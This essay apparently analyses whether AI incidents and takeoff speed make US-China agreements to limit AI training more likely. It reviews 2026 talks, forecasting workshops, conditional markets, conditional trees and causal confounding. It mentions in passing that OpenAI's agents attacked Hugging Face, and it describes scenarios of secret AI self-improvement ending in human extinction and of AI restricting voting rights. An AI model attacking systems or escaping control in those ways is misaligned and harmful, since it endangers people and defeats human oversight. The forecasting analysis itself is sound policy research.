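One possible reason is a series of technology outages in the United States that month, after which Trump replaced the country's top cybersecurity official. Officials repeatedly said the outages were not deliberate attacks, but the outages added to fears that AI would make attacks more common, according to PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026). An incident can act as a warning shot even if AI was not involved, as long as people think it might have been. But the Republicans had also just suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, and voters in both parties had turned against the unlimited construction of data centres. Trump may also have wanted something to announce after a trip with few results.

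### What the two governments accepted and refused

By the end of November the results on each level were as follows.

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to it in September, but hadn't finished it by mid-November |
| Shared testing practice | Bessent expected an exchange of methods, which is the weaker form |
| Transparency about training | No agreement |
| Limits on training | No agreement, and Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI |
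| Moratorium | No agreement, for the same reason |

The "joint guardrails" could end up at any level or none. Frudd quotes Bessent saying the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, a goal that rules out most of what the upper levels would require.

Xi has asked for safety and human control, but his published remarks at these summits don't call for slower development. McGuire thinks China won't accept real limits as long as it believes it can catch up. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States, if it is so worried, doesn't regulate its own companies first instead of racing ahead. Each country can therefore cite the other's pace to justify its own.

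Transparency faces a separate obstacle, because checking an advanced model may require giving outsiders its code, training data and internal parameters. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would become a cover for spying. According to Geopolitechs, China would probably treat such deep inspection as a red line. An expert quoted in aisafetychina, a newsletter about AI safety in China, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow steps from the two lowest levels, such as technical exchanges on testing and communication about incidents.

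Incidents can also make governments compete harder. In the interview quoted by Frudd, Bessent claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and concluded that American companies must stay at the frontier to defend the country. The claim was false, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. A government that blames its rival for AI attacks has a reason to build stronger AI, though the same incident could lead another government to seek a treaty.

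### The Harris brothers' argument

Perhaps no incident in 2026 was bad enough to make governments agree. In an October 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, Jeremie and Edouard Harris said they expect a much worse incident to change what leaders do. Their company, Gladstone AI, published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024.

The Harris brothers expect an AI system to cause a disaster that kills people. Jeremie Harris gave the example of 93 million people losing power for a month, with two million deaths. He expects Trump to negotiate directly with Xi afterwards. He thinks a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The United States would also need to be sure that China had stopped, and he says the technology to verify this doesn't exist yet. The brothers therefore want the government to prepare ways of enforcing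 a deal before the disaster.

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, which is normally hard to get, but two million deaths would probably change senators' minds as well as Trump's. In 1963 the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19, seven weeks after the signing. Speed is a better reason than the two-thirds rule to expect a deal between leaders instead of a treaty, because such a deal could be made without a Senate vote, as the Hotline Agreement was.

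A deal of this kind would also be easier to abandon. Trump has about two years left in office, and according to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers already doubt that American promises survive a change of government. A deal meant to slow AI for a decade would have to outlast both leaders.

The brothers' argument about verification is stronger, given the lead times described earlier. After a sudden disaster, the two countries would probably have to choose between very intrusive inspections and a crude shutdown of large data centres. Preparing beforehand would give them better options and would be useful even if the disaster never came.

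Their argument also doesn't cover how likely such a disaster is before the point of no return. Suppose such a disaster would lead to a deal 70 percent of the time, and nothing else would. If the chance of a disaster in time is 50 percent in a slow takeoff and 10 percent in a fast one, the chance of a deal is 35 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can be confident that a disaster would lead to a deal and still not expect one.

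Others who expect leaders to respond to a disaster disagree about how to prepare. McGuire accepts that an AI equivalent of the missile crisis might change China's priorities but considers it reckless to wait for one. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24, and expects China to negotiate once it is far enough behind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes will kill people "repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, small incidents may not lead governments to agree, even when people die.

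### Other explanations for the 2026 talks

The American and Chinese presidents were going to meet in 2026 whatever happened in AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2025 that they might meet four times the following year, according to the Greek news site Euro2day. They had agreed on a truce in their trade war that October, after American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Governments want results to announce at summits, and an incident channel requires few concessions from either side.

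The AI talks were closely tied to trade. The US Treasury led the American side, and R Street objected that a finance ministry might pursue binding commitments because they look like summit achievements. China had its own commercial motive. An economist quoted by The Straits Times said that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best chance to do it. Friendly talks about AI could help with that even if Chinese leaders weren't worried about AI.

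But better trade relations don't explain the timing very well. The truce had been in place for about six months before the Treasury official put AI on the agenda, and in that time the administration had shown little interest in AI safety talks. Geopolitechs and the American officials quoted in May both connect the change to Mythos. Most plausibly, the two governments were meeting because of the truce, and Mythos gave them a reason to discuss AI. If Mythos had appeared at the height of the trade war, they might not have talked.

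Fast progress in AI is a possible confounder for the claim that warning shots lead governments to agree, because it makes incidents more likely and also gives governments other reasons to talk, such as fear of a rival's new weapons. Talks may therefore become more common in years with many incidents even if the incidents don't cause them.

The coming months may help separate these explanations, because relations have begun to worsen. In late November China protested against reported US plans for new tariffs, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that on 1 December China accused the United States of "smearing" it by warning American companies about doing business there. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami later in December, and the trade truce expires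 in January. If the truce collapses but the incident channel survives, fear of AI was probably an important cause of the channel. If both collapse together, the channel was probably a by-product of better trade relations.

### How far one sequence can move a forecast

The events of 2026 support a weak version of the warning-shot claim, that alarming incidents make limited agreements more likely. They support it only a little, because the two governments might well have agreed on a channel anyway. Suppose someone gives the weak version a 50 percent chance of being true at the start of the year. They think the results of 2026 had a 60 percent chance of happening if it's true, and a 40 percent chance if it's false. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

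P(weak version | 2026) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

Suppose this person puts the chance of limits on training at 20 percent if the weak version is true and 5 percent if it's false. Their forecast for such limits rises from 12.5 percent to 14 percent. These inputs are made up, but anyone who thinks the talks had several other causes will get a similarly small change.

The evidence against a stronger version is better. Suppose the claim is that incidents as serious as the Hugging Face breach bring limits on training within four months, and that someone starts by giving it a 20 percent chance. If it were true, four months without limits would have only a 20 percent chance of happening, compared with 98 percent if it were false. The same rule then gives

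P(strong version | no limits) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.05

None of this is strong evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster that kills thousands or millions of people, because nothing like that happened. Someone who agreed with the Harris brothers in October has little reason to change their mind because of what happened in November.

The time these steps took may be the most useful evidence on how takeoff speed affects agreement. Five months passed between the Treasury official's announcement in April and the agreement on a channel in September, and the channel was still unfinished in mid-November. That is nearly seven months for the least demanding level of agreement, between two governments that were already meeting regularly. Real fear would shorten this, as it did after Chernobyl, but at the 2026 pace a six-month takeoff would be over before the governments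 had finished the channel.

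## How conditional forecasts are obtained

Most of the probabilities of agreement given so far were invented to show how an argument works, or were one person's judgement. Forecasters have more systematic ways to estimate them, from two-day workshops to betting markets. All of these methods involve asking people how likely one event is if another happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such questions because unconditional forecasts are little use to officials. An official told that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't learn whether any decision of theirs would change that chance.

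### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, describes the procedure:

1. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. They varied takeoff speed, together with the related question of whether one developer or many would lead, and how far companies and countries cooperated.
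2. Specialists listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, called indicators, and ranked them.
3. For the top twenty or so, the group chose policies that might make a difference and wrote questions about them.
4. Small teams, each with at least one professional forecaster, gave their probabilities.
5. The organisers reported the median answer.

Two of the scenarios include an international agreement. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational body controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals. In "The Pause Perdures", society has decided not to go much beyond the AI of 2023. The group that worked on this scenario imagined that terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, news coverage builds support for a pause, and the United States proposes a ban on training runs above about 10^28 operations. China resists at first,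 then agrees because its supply of AI chips depends on joining.

In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly lets an AI improve itself in 2028, and humanity is extinct by 2030. This scenario alone can't show whether the speed or the secrecy prevented an agreement. Scenarios like this one help people think of questions, but they change too many things at once to isolate the effect of speed.

The main forecasts about government action were as follows.

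| Forecast made in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty by 2030 that requires mutual transparency about large training runs | 16% |
| The US restricts computing power for training by 2025, if a moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% |
| The US does so without such a catastrophe | 10% |
| The US requires developers to report large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| The US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% |
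| The Chinese president does so | 5% |

On average only five or six people answered each question, so one person changing their mind could noticeably move a median. Aldred advises readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

The 30 and 10 percent figures are the closest the workshop came to testing the warning-shot argument, which participants repeatedly gave as their reason. But their "moderate catastrophe" category was very broad, covering any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led to "a public statement of concern from at least one head of state, cabinet member" or similarly senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A disaster that killed nobody could qualify if a British cabinet minister publicly expressed concern about it. Participants gave such an event an 80 percent chance by 2030, compared with 2 percent for AI killing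 more than a tenth of humanity.

Learning that such a broad condition has been met changes a forecast little. If the 30 and 10 percent figures also held for 2030, the overall chance of restrictions would be 26 percent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10), so news of a moderate catastrophe would raise the forecast by only four points. The 30 percent figure is also a poor guide to how the United States would respond to a disaster that killed thousands of people, because most of the events it covers would be much smaller.

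The workshop didn't split the treaty forecast by takeoff speed, even though speed was one of the factors behind the scenarios. The 16 percent figure is therefore compatible with every view described earlier. If a fast takeoff has a 30 percent chance and every other future counts as slow, 16 percent overall could mean 0 percent under fast takeoff and 23 percent under slow, 16 percent under both, or 53 percent under fast and 0 percent under slow.

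Participants did answer some questions in the opposite direction, about how a policy would affect AI progress. One policy would stop language models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces. Participants gave it a 7 percent chance by 2027. They put the chance that AI agents would improve the software around themselves at 90 percent without the policy and 67 percent with it. Taken at face value, these figures also imply a forecast of the policy given self-improvement:

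P(policy | self-improvement) = (0.07 × 0.67) / (0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90) ≈ 5 percent

So the policy is slightly less likely in futures with self-improvement, at 5 percent instead of 7, because the policy makes self-improvement less likely, not because self-improvement makes governments less willing to act. This is the problem mentioned earlier with defining "fast" by the speed that actually occurs, and any question about agreement and takeoff has to avoid it.

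### Conditional questions on platforms

Metaculus has offered conditional questions since February 2023. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that each pair combines two existing questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. In the site's example, the community gave a 56 percent chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing search engine reached 5 percent of the market, and 44 percent if it didn't. A pair can reveal that two people who agree on the chance of each event separately disagree about how the events are connected.

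Once the parent resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecasts for the branch that happened and annuls the rest. Forecasters still have a reason to be honest about both. Suppose someone thinks the condition has probability *f*, and that the outcome has probability *p* if the condition is met. If they report *q*, their expected score from this branch is

*f* × [*p* × (score for *q* if yes) + (1 − *p*) × (score for *q* if no)]

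The factor *f* multiplies the whole expected score, so it doesn't change which *q* is best. Under any scoring rule that rewards honesty on ordinary questions, the best answer is still *q* = *p*. But a smaller *f* reduces how much a careful answer adds to the expected score. If a fast takeoff has a 5 percent chance, an hour spent on the fast branch adds a twentieth of what it would add on a question that is sure to count.

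At least one pair concerned an AI treaty between the United States and China. It was part of Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran until the end of 2024. Eleven forecasters gave the treaty a 1 percent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 percent chance if it didn't. The condition was met and there was no treaty, so Metaculus resolved the first branch as no and annulled the second. The forecasters probably saw a ban as a sign of bad relations rather than as something that would itself prevent a treaty, but a conditional forecast doesn't show which.

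Other questions include the condition in their wording and have only one branch. In August 2025, 34 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. This is weak evidence that a terrible incident would not produce an adequate agreement, because "insufficient" is a matter of opinion and the response could be insufficient even if governments signed a treaty.

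Takeoff speed is awkward to use as a condition on Metaculus because the condition has to be a yes-or-no question, although the outcome can be a number or a date. The same August 2025 page shows an estimate from 332 forecasters of 32.3 months between a weak form of human-level AI and superintelligence. To use that forecast as a condition, someone would have to turn it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gap is under 12 months, and the "no" branch would then combine 13-month takeoffs with 13-year ones.

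### Conditional markets

In a conditional market, people bet on the outcome and get their money back if the condition isn't met. On Manifold, where people bet with a currency called mana, the creator of such a market can resolve it yes if the condition and the outcome both happen, no if only the condition happens, and N/A (not applicable) if the condition isn't met.

A Manifold question about a proposed new type of share works through an example. In an evenly balanced market, a bet of 100 mana on yes buys about 190 shares, which pay one mana each if the market resolves yes. If it resolves N/A, the bettor gets the original 100 mana back. With *f* and *p* as before,

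Expected profit = *f* × (190*p* − 100)

This is positive if *p* is above about 53 percent, whatever *f* is. A bettor can therefore ignore the chance of a fast takeoff when choosing a side in a market on agreement given fast takeoff. The price should settle near bettors' collective estimate of P(agreement | fast).

When a conditional market resolves N/A, bettors get their stakes back but aren't compensated for the wait. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* asks whether leading AI researchers and leading AIs will agree on a safe way to make AI more capable, once human-level AI exists. The market, which stood at 35 percent, resolves N/A if there is no such AI by 2050. Someone who bets 100 mana today could wait more than 20 years to get the same 100 mana back. People who expect the condition to fail therefore have little reason to bet, even if they know a lot about the outcome.

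Running two ordinary markets, one on a fast takeoff and one on a fast takeoff with an agreement, avoids refunds. Dividing the second price by the first gives the conditional probability, but the division magnifies small errors. If the first market is at 10 percent and the second at 1 percent, the implied probability of an agreement given a fast takeoff is 10 percent. If the second price is rounded to the nearest whole percent, the implied probability could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. Few people would bother to correct such an error, since someone who thinks 1 percent is too high has to stake 99 mana to win 1.

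### Conditional trees

Platforms and markets depend on someone choosing a good condition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, tested a way of finding good conditions between May 2022 and October 2023. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy). A typical interview lasted an hour:

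1. The interviewee estimated the chance of the "ultimate question", whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They suggested events that might happen by an earlier date such as 2030, were at least 10 percent likely, and would greatly increase that chance.
3. They picked the best one and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened.
4. Assuming it had happened, they repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070.

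The result is a tree in which each event changes the probability of the ones after it. The events only have to be evidence about the outcome; they don't have to cause it. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events instead of more likely, duller ones. The researchers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to select questions for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. The survey software prompted people to revise their answers if P(event) × P(extinction | event) was higher than their overall P(extinction), because the probability that both the event and extinction happen can't exceed the probability of extinction.

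### The value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer. An event scores highly if it's reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. For an indicator *c* and an agreement *A*, the formula is

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*A* | *c*), P(*A*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*A* | not *c*), P(*A*))

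D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event whose probability changes from *q* to *p*, it is

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The most anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself, which is worth

Maximum = −P(*A*) log₂ P(*A*) − (1 − P(*A*)) log₂(1 − P(*A*))

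Dividing the first number by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty that the indicator should remove on average.

This example uses invented numbers. The outcome is an agreement to limit training. The indicator is whether AI gets from the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's first milestone, to human level within 12 months, which would be an early sign of a fast takeoff. A forecaster gives the indicator a 40 percent chance of occurring. They put the chance of agreement at 15 percent if the indicator occurs and 40 percent if it doesn't, so the overall chance of agreement is 30 percent.

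1. If the indicator happens, the forecast falls from 30 to 15 percent, and D(0.15, 0.30) = 0.088.
2. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 40 percent, and D(0.40, 0.30) = 0.033.
3. The average is 0.4 × 0.088 + 0.6 × 0.033 = 0.055.
4. The maximum for a 30 percent forecast is 0.881.
5. The indicator removes 0.055/0.881, or about 6 percent of the uncertainty.

Learning the answer could halve the forecast, but it would remove only six percent of the uncertainty because this forecaster would still be quite unsure whether there would be an agreement. Learning whether a more dramatic event will happen can reduce uncertainty even less if the event is unlikely. Suppose an AI disaster would raise the chance of agreement from 30 to 80 percent, but has only a 2 percent chance of happening. Learning whether it will happen would remove less than 2 percent of the uncertainty.

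The measure doesn't show which way the forecast would move. Suppose a second forecaster also gives the indicator 40 percent, but puts agreement at 45 percent if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. This person's overall forecast is also 30 percent, and the indicator would also remove about 6 percent of their uncertainty. But they hold the opposite view from the first forecaster about how speed affects the chance of agreement. McCaslin and colleagues measure this separately with the value of discrimination, which is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Here it would be negative, because the two forecasters give the same overall forecast now but would be 30 points apart if the indicator happened.

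In the study, the superforecasters' top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove, on average, 6.3 percent of their uncertainty about extinction. The second-ranked question, at 3.6 percent, was whether there would be a kind of warning shot in which AI systems restrict many people's rights, for example by preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from their trees with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, none of which scored above 0.3 percent. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

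Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked several of the tree questions because the same eight superforecasters had already rated them highly, and they picked the platform questions because they were popular. All eight were also sceptics who gave extinction less than a 1 percent chance. The method still seems useful, because popularity is a poor guide to what would change a forecast. One popular question, about restrictions on computing power, would have removed only 0.13 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

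Nobody seems to have published a conditional tree with an international agreement as the ultimate question, but the interviews would be easy to adapt. An interviewer could ask someone who expects the United States and China to sign limits on training by 2040 what would have to happen by 2030, and whether a fast or slow takeoff would be among the three most important events.

### Tabletop exercises

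In a tabletop exercise, people play the roles of governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. A facilitator describes the situation, the players negotiate and choose their actions, and the facilitator decides what happens next. Each round might represent a few months. The AI Futures Project offers to run an exercise of this kind for other groups. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a similar game about a race to build advanced AI, described 43 games in a 2024 paper. International agreements came up repeatedly in those games, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

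An organiser could run the same game ten times with a slow takeoff and ten times with a fast one, then count the agreements. If players reached agreement in six of the ten slow games, that result would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. More games would narrow this range, but they would only improve the estimate of how often players agree in this particular game, which is not the same as P(agreement | slow).

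How often players reach an agreement depends heavily on the rules. A facilitator who thinks inspections work may let the players detect cheating, which makes an agreement more attractive. The facilitator also decides when incidents happen and how much each side knows, and forecasters disagree about both. The players don't face voters or generals, and they lose nothing if they give up a lead. They may also agree to keep the game interesting, or refuse because they want to win it. People who sign up for an exercise about AI risk have probably thought about the subject more than most heads of government.

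Games are more useful as a source of reasons to revise a forecast. Players might quickly reach a deal, for example, and then discover that nobody has the authority to let inspectors into a data centre. A forecaster who had overlooked that step could lower their estimate. Organisers could also ask players for their real-world forecasts before and after the game, and what changed their minds. Those forecasts would be probabilities, though still only the players' opinions.

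### Surveys with scenarios

Survey researchers can describe a future and ask people to assume it when making a forecast, as Müller and Bostrom did in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median probability given for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI varied across their four groups, from 5 to 15 percent.

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that used test results as conditions. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters imagined that AI systems had achieved certain results in evaluations, then estimated how likely AI progress was to speed up sharply because AI was doing the research. An advantage of such conditions is that people may soon find out whether they hold. A similar survey could also ask about diplomacy, and governments would know which of its forecasts applied before takeoff was over.

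The Forecasting Research Institute has also used scenarios to study the economy. Respondents chose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economic effects of rapid progress. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, while experts expected about 4 percent in the rapid scenario. Researchers could ask for the chance of a treaty in each scenario in the same way.

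The nearest published example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, part of its regular survey of an expert panel. It asked how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model, and it asked many questions separately for different scenarios of AI progress. However, one government restricting one model isn't an international agreement. The scenarios also describe how capable AI will be by the end of 2030 rather than how fast takeoff will be, so a fast takeoff that starts in 2035 could follow any of them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the panel's slowest scenario describes something close to human-level AI. Respondents pick the scenario that matches best, so "slow" also covers futures with much less progress than it describes.

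No published survey or forecasting platform seems to ask for the probability of an international agreement separately under fast and slow takeoff. People discuss how takeoff speed would affect agreement in essays and interviews, usually without giving numbers or defining "fast" or "slow" takeoff.

### A model pair of questions

The following pair is a draft of what forecasters could answer. It uses limits on training as the level of agreement.

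> **Fast:** If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2040 and the step from there to superintelligence takes 12 months or less, will the United States and China sign an agreement to limit training?
>
> **Slow:** If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2040 and the step from there to superintelligence takes three years or more, will the United States and China sign an agreement to limit training?

Both questions use the same definitions:

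- Human-level AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. A panel of nine people, named in advance, decides by majority when each has arrived.
- If government restrictions slow the transition, the panel estimates how long it would have taken without them, and that estimate determines the speed.
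- An agreement is a published text, signed for both governments, that commits each to cap the size of training runs or confine large runs to agreed sites, and to enforce this on every developer in its territory. It counts even if neither legislature has ratified it.
- The two governments must sign after the questions open, before superintelligence arrives, and no later than the end of 2045.

These invented cases show how the questions would resolve.

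| What happens | Fast question | Slow question |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI in March 2031, superintelligence in October 2031, no agreement | No | Annulled |
| Human-level AI in January 2030, limits signed in 2032, and the panel thinks superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2034 | Annulled | Yes |
| Limits signed in 2029, human-level AI in 2034, and the panel thinks superintelligence would otherwise have come eight months later | Yes | Annulled |
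| Human-level AI in 2035, superintelligence in 2039, and only an incident channel | Annulled | No |
| Human-level AI in 2033, superintelligence 20 months later | Annulled | Annulled |

The rule about restrictions is the hardest to apply because the panel must judge how fast takeoff would have been without them. But if the questions used the actual speed, the second and third cases could both count as slow takeoffs with an agreement, even though the third would have been fast without one.

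On Metaculus, forecasts for fast and slow takeoff would need two conditions, one for a transition of 12 months or less and one for a transition of three years or more. Forecasters would use only the "yes" branch of each. With only one condition, the "no" branch would also include intermediate speeds and futures where human-level AI never arrives.

The questions count agreements signed before or during takeoff. Also asking forecasters when they expect an agreement to be signed would show which kind they have in mind.

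Small differences in wording may affect forecasts. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* was about whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty, and in January 2025 the forecast for 2030 was 35 percent. Three months earlier, the forecast for the same year on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was 20 percent. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the wording could also explain the gap, since countries sign treaties that they never ratify. Requiring a published text also matters, because leaders can announce an understanding without putting it in writing.

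Limits on training may be so unlikely that most people answer 1 or 2 percent to both questions, which would show little about the effect of takeoff speed. Organisers could add a second pair of questions with a less demanding outcome. Manifold (2026) has a question on whether the two governments will commit to a shared technical benchmark for AI safety by the end of 2027, and a joint statement is enough for it to resolve yes. The same question with a later deadline would work as an outcome for shared testing practice.

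Forecasters should also estimate the chance of each takeoff speed, the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years, and the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2040. They should estimate the overall chance of an agreement by the same deadline too. If they also give conditional forecasts for the in-between speeds and for no human-level AI by 2040, the organisers could check that the conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each case, add up to the overall forecast, as McCaslin and colleagues did. The organisers could then ask people to revise inconsistent answers.

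The choice of respondents matters because few people know both AI and diplomacy well. One option is the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used it with 15 experts to decide what AI forecasters should study, and one of the top priorities was how to make forecasts useful for decisions. Respondents should also come from both the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese AI experts on which risks they believe in and which remedies look promising. Adding the two questions to it would show whether Chinese experts expect takeoff speed to affect their own government the way American forecasters assume.

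## Why conditional forecasts are hard to check

Suppose forecasters answer the two questions above, and AI then goes from human level to superintelligence in seven months. The organisers can score the answers to the fast question but have to discard the answers to the slow one. They learn a little about each person's view of fast takeoffs but nothing about whether speed matters, because that depends on the difference between the two answers.

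### Only one branch happens

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table gives the scores of three invented forecasters if takeoff is fast and there is no agreement.

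| Forecaster's view | Chance of agreement if fast | Chance if slow | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff helps | 15% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Speed doesn't matter | 15% | 15% | 0.02 |
| Fast takeoff helps | 45% | 20% | 0.20 |

The first two people disagree about whether speed matters, but they get the same score. The third does worse, though a single outcome is weak evidence. Someone who had thought the first and third equally likely to be right would now favour the first by only 61 to 39, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome (0.85 and 0.55).

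Scoring more questions helps somewhat. A person who answered 200 pairs on different subjects would have about 200 scored answers, enough to check their calibration. But the most interesting conditions are often unlikely. If each had a 5 percent chance, only about ten of the scored answers would come from cases where the condition was met.

A perfect forecasting record does not show that forecasts for conditions that never occurred were correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are correct for observable conditions from forecasts that are also correct for counterfactual ones. For example, climate scientists who predict temperatures under several levels of air pollution will only ever see one of those levels.

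Organisers can get some results sooner by asking about earlier events, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its conditional trees. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, recommends using the same template for rare disasters and for events frequent enough to test calibration, such as model releases and minor security incidents. For agreements, one such frequent event might be whether the United States and China hold their next round of talks on time if a new model alarms them. Someone who predicts these events well deserves more trust when forecasting limits on training, although predicting meetings may be a different skill from predicting treaties.

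### Running the same world twice

Researchers can observe both branches only in a world they can run twice. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight one another. They tested conditional forecasts in this way:

1. The computer plays a game to turn 60, and the researchers produce a report on the state of the world.
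2. They copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy, for example by adding 500 gold to one civilisation's treasury or turning its government into a republic.
3. The computer plays on from the changed copy.
4. AI models read the report and forecast later turns, once without knowing about the change and once knowing about it.
5. The researchers score both forecasts against what happened in the changed game.

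All nine models in the main comparison did better when the prompt included the change, but the average gains were small, between 0.01 and 0.06. Lee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine, a meaningless condition to test whether the word "if" alone would make its forecasts worse. Its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. The researchers conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition. It may have treated the switch as relevant without correctly predicting its effects.

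Researchers could also replay the game from the same turn hundreds of times with different random numbers and count how often an event happens. They could then compare a forecast of 30 percent with that frequency instead of with a single outcome.

It's unclear how far success at forecasting Freeciv games would carry over to diplomacy. The computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to adaptive, human-like adversaries. Governments negotiating over AI are adversaries of this kind. When ten people forecast the game in a pilot, their average forecast was no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

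### A conditional probability is not an effect

Even a perfectly accurate pair of conditional forecasts may not show that takeoff speed affects agreement. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example from AI policy. A FutureSearch employee asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages if US legislators paused the most advanced AI training before the end of 2026, and if they didn't. The model's forecasts were about 62 percent with a pause and 8 percent without one.

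The forecast gave the pause only a 1.5 percent chance and was based on the assumption that legislators would act so quickly only after some great shock. That shock, rather than the pause, would probably cause the disasters. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast, but "worse than useless" to someone deciding whether to support a pause.

The same thing can happen with takeoff speed. Suppose relations between the United States and China are good in half of all futures. When they are good, the countries race less, so takeoff is slow 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when they are bad. Good relations also raise the chance of an agreement from 5 to 30 percent. In this example, speed itself has no effect on agreement. These invented numbers give the following results for 2,000 futures.

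| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Good relations | 210 agreements in 700 futures (30%) | 90 in 300 (30%) |
| Bad relations | 15 in 300 (5%) | 35 in 700 (5%) |
| All | 225 in 1,000 (22.5%) | 125 in 1,000 (12.5%) |

The probability of agreement is 22.5 percent given slow takeoff and 12.5 percent given fast takeoff, although speed makes no difference within either row. Relations are a confounder because they influence both speed and agreement.

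Someone who only wants to predict an agreement can use the 22.5 and 12.5 percent figures as they stand, since a slow takeoff would be evidence of good relations. But the figures would mislead an official who wants to slow AI down to give diplomats more time, because slowing it would not improve relations.

The official could ask for forecasts under good and bad relations separately, then give each the same weight for both speeds:

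P(agreement | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5 percent

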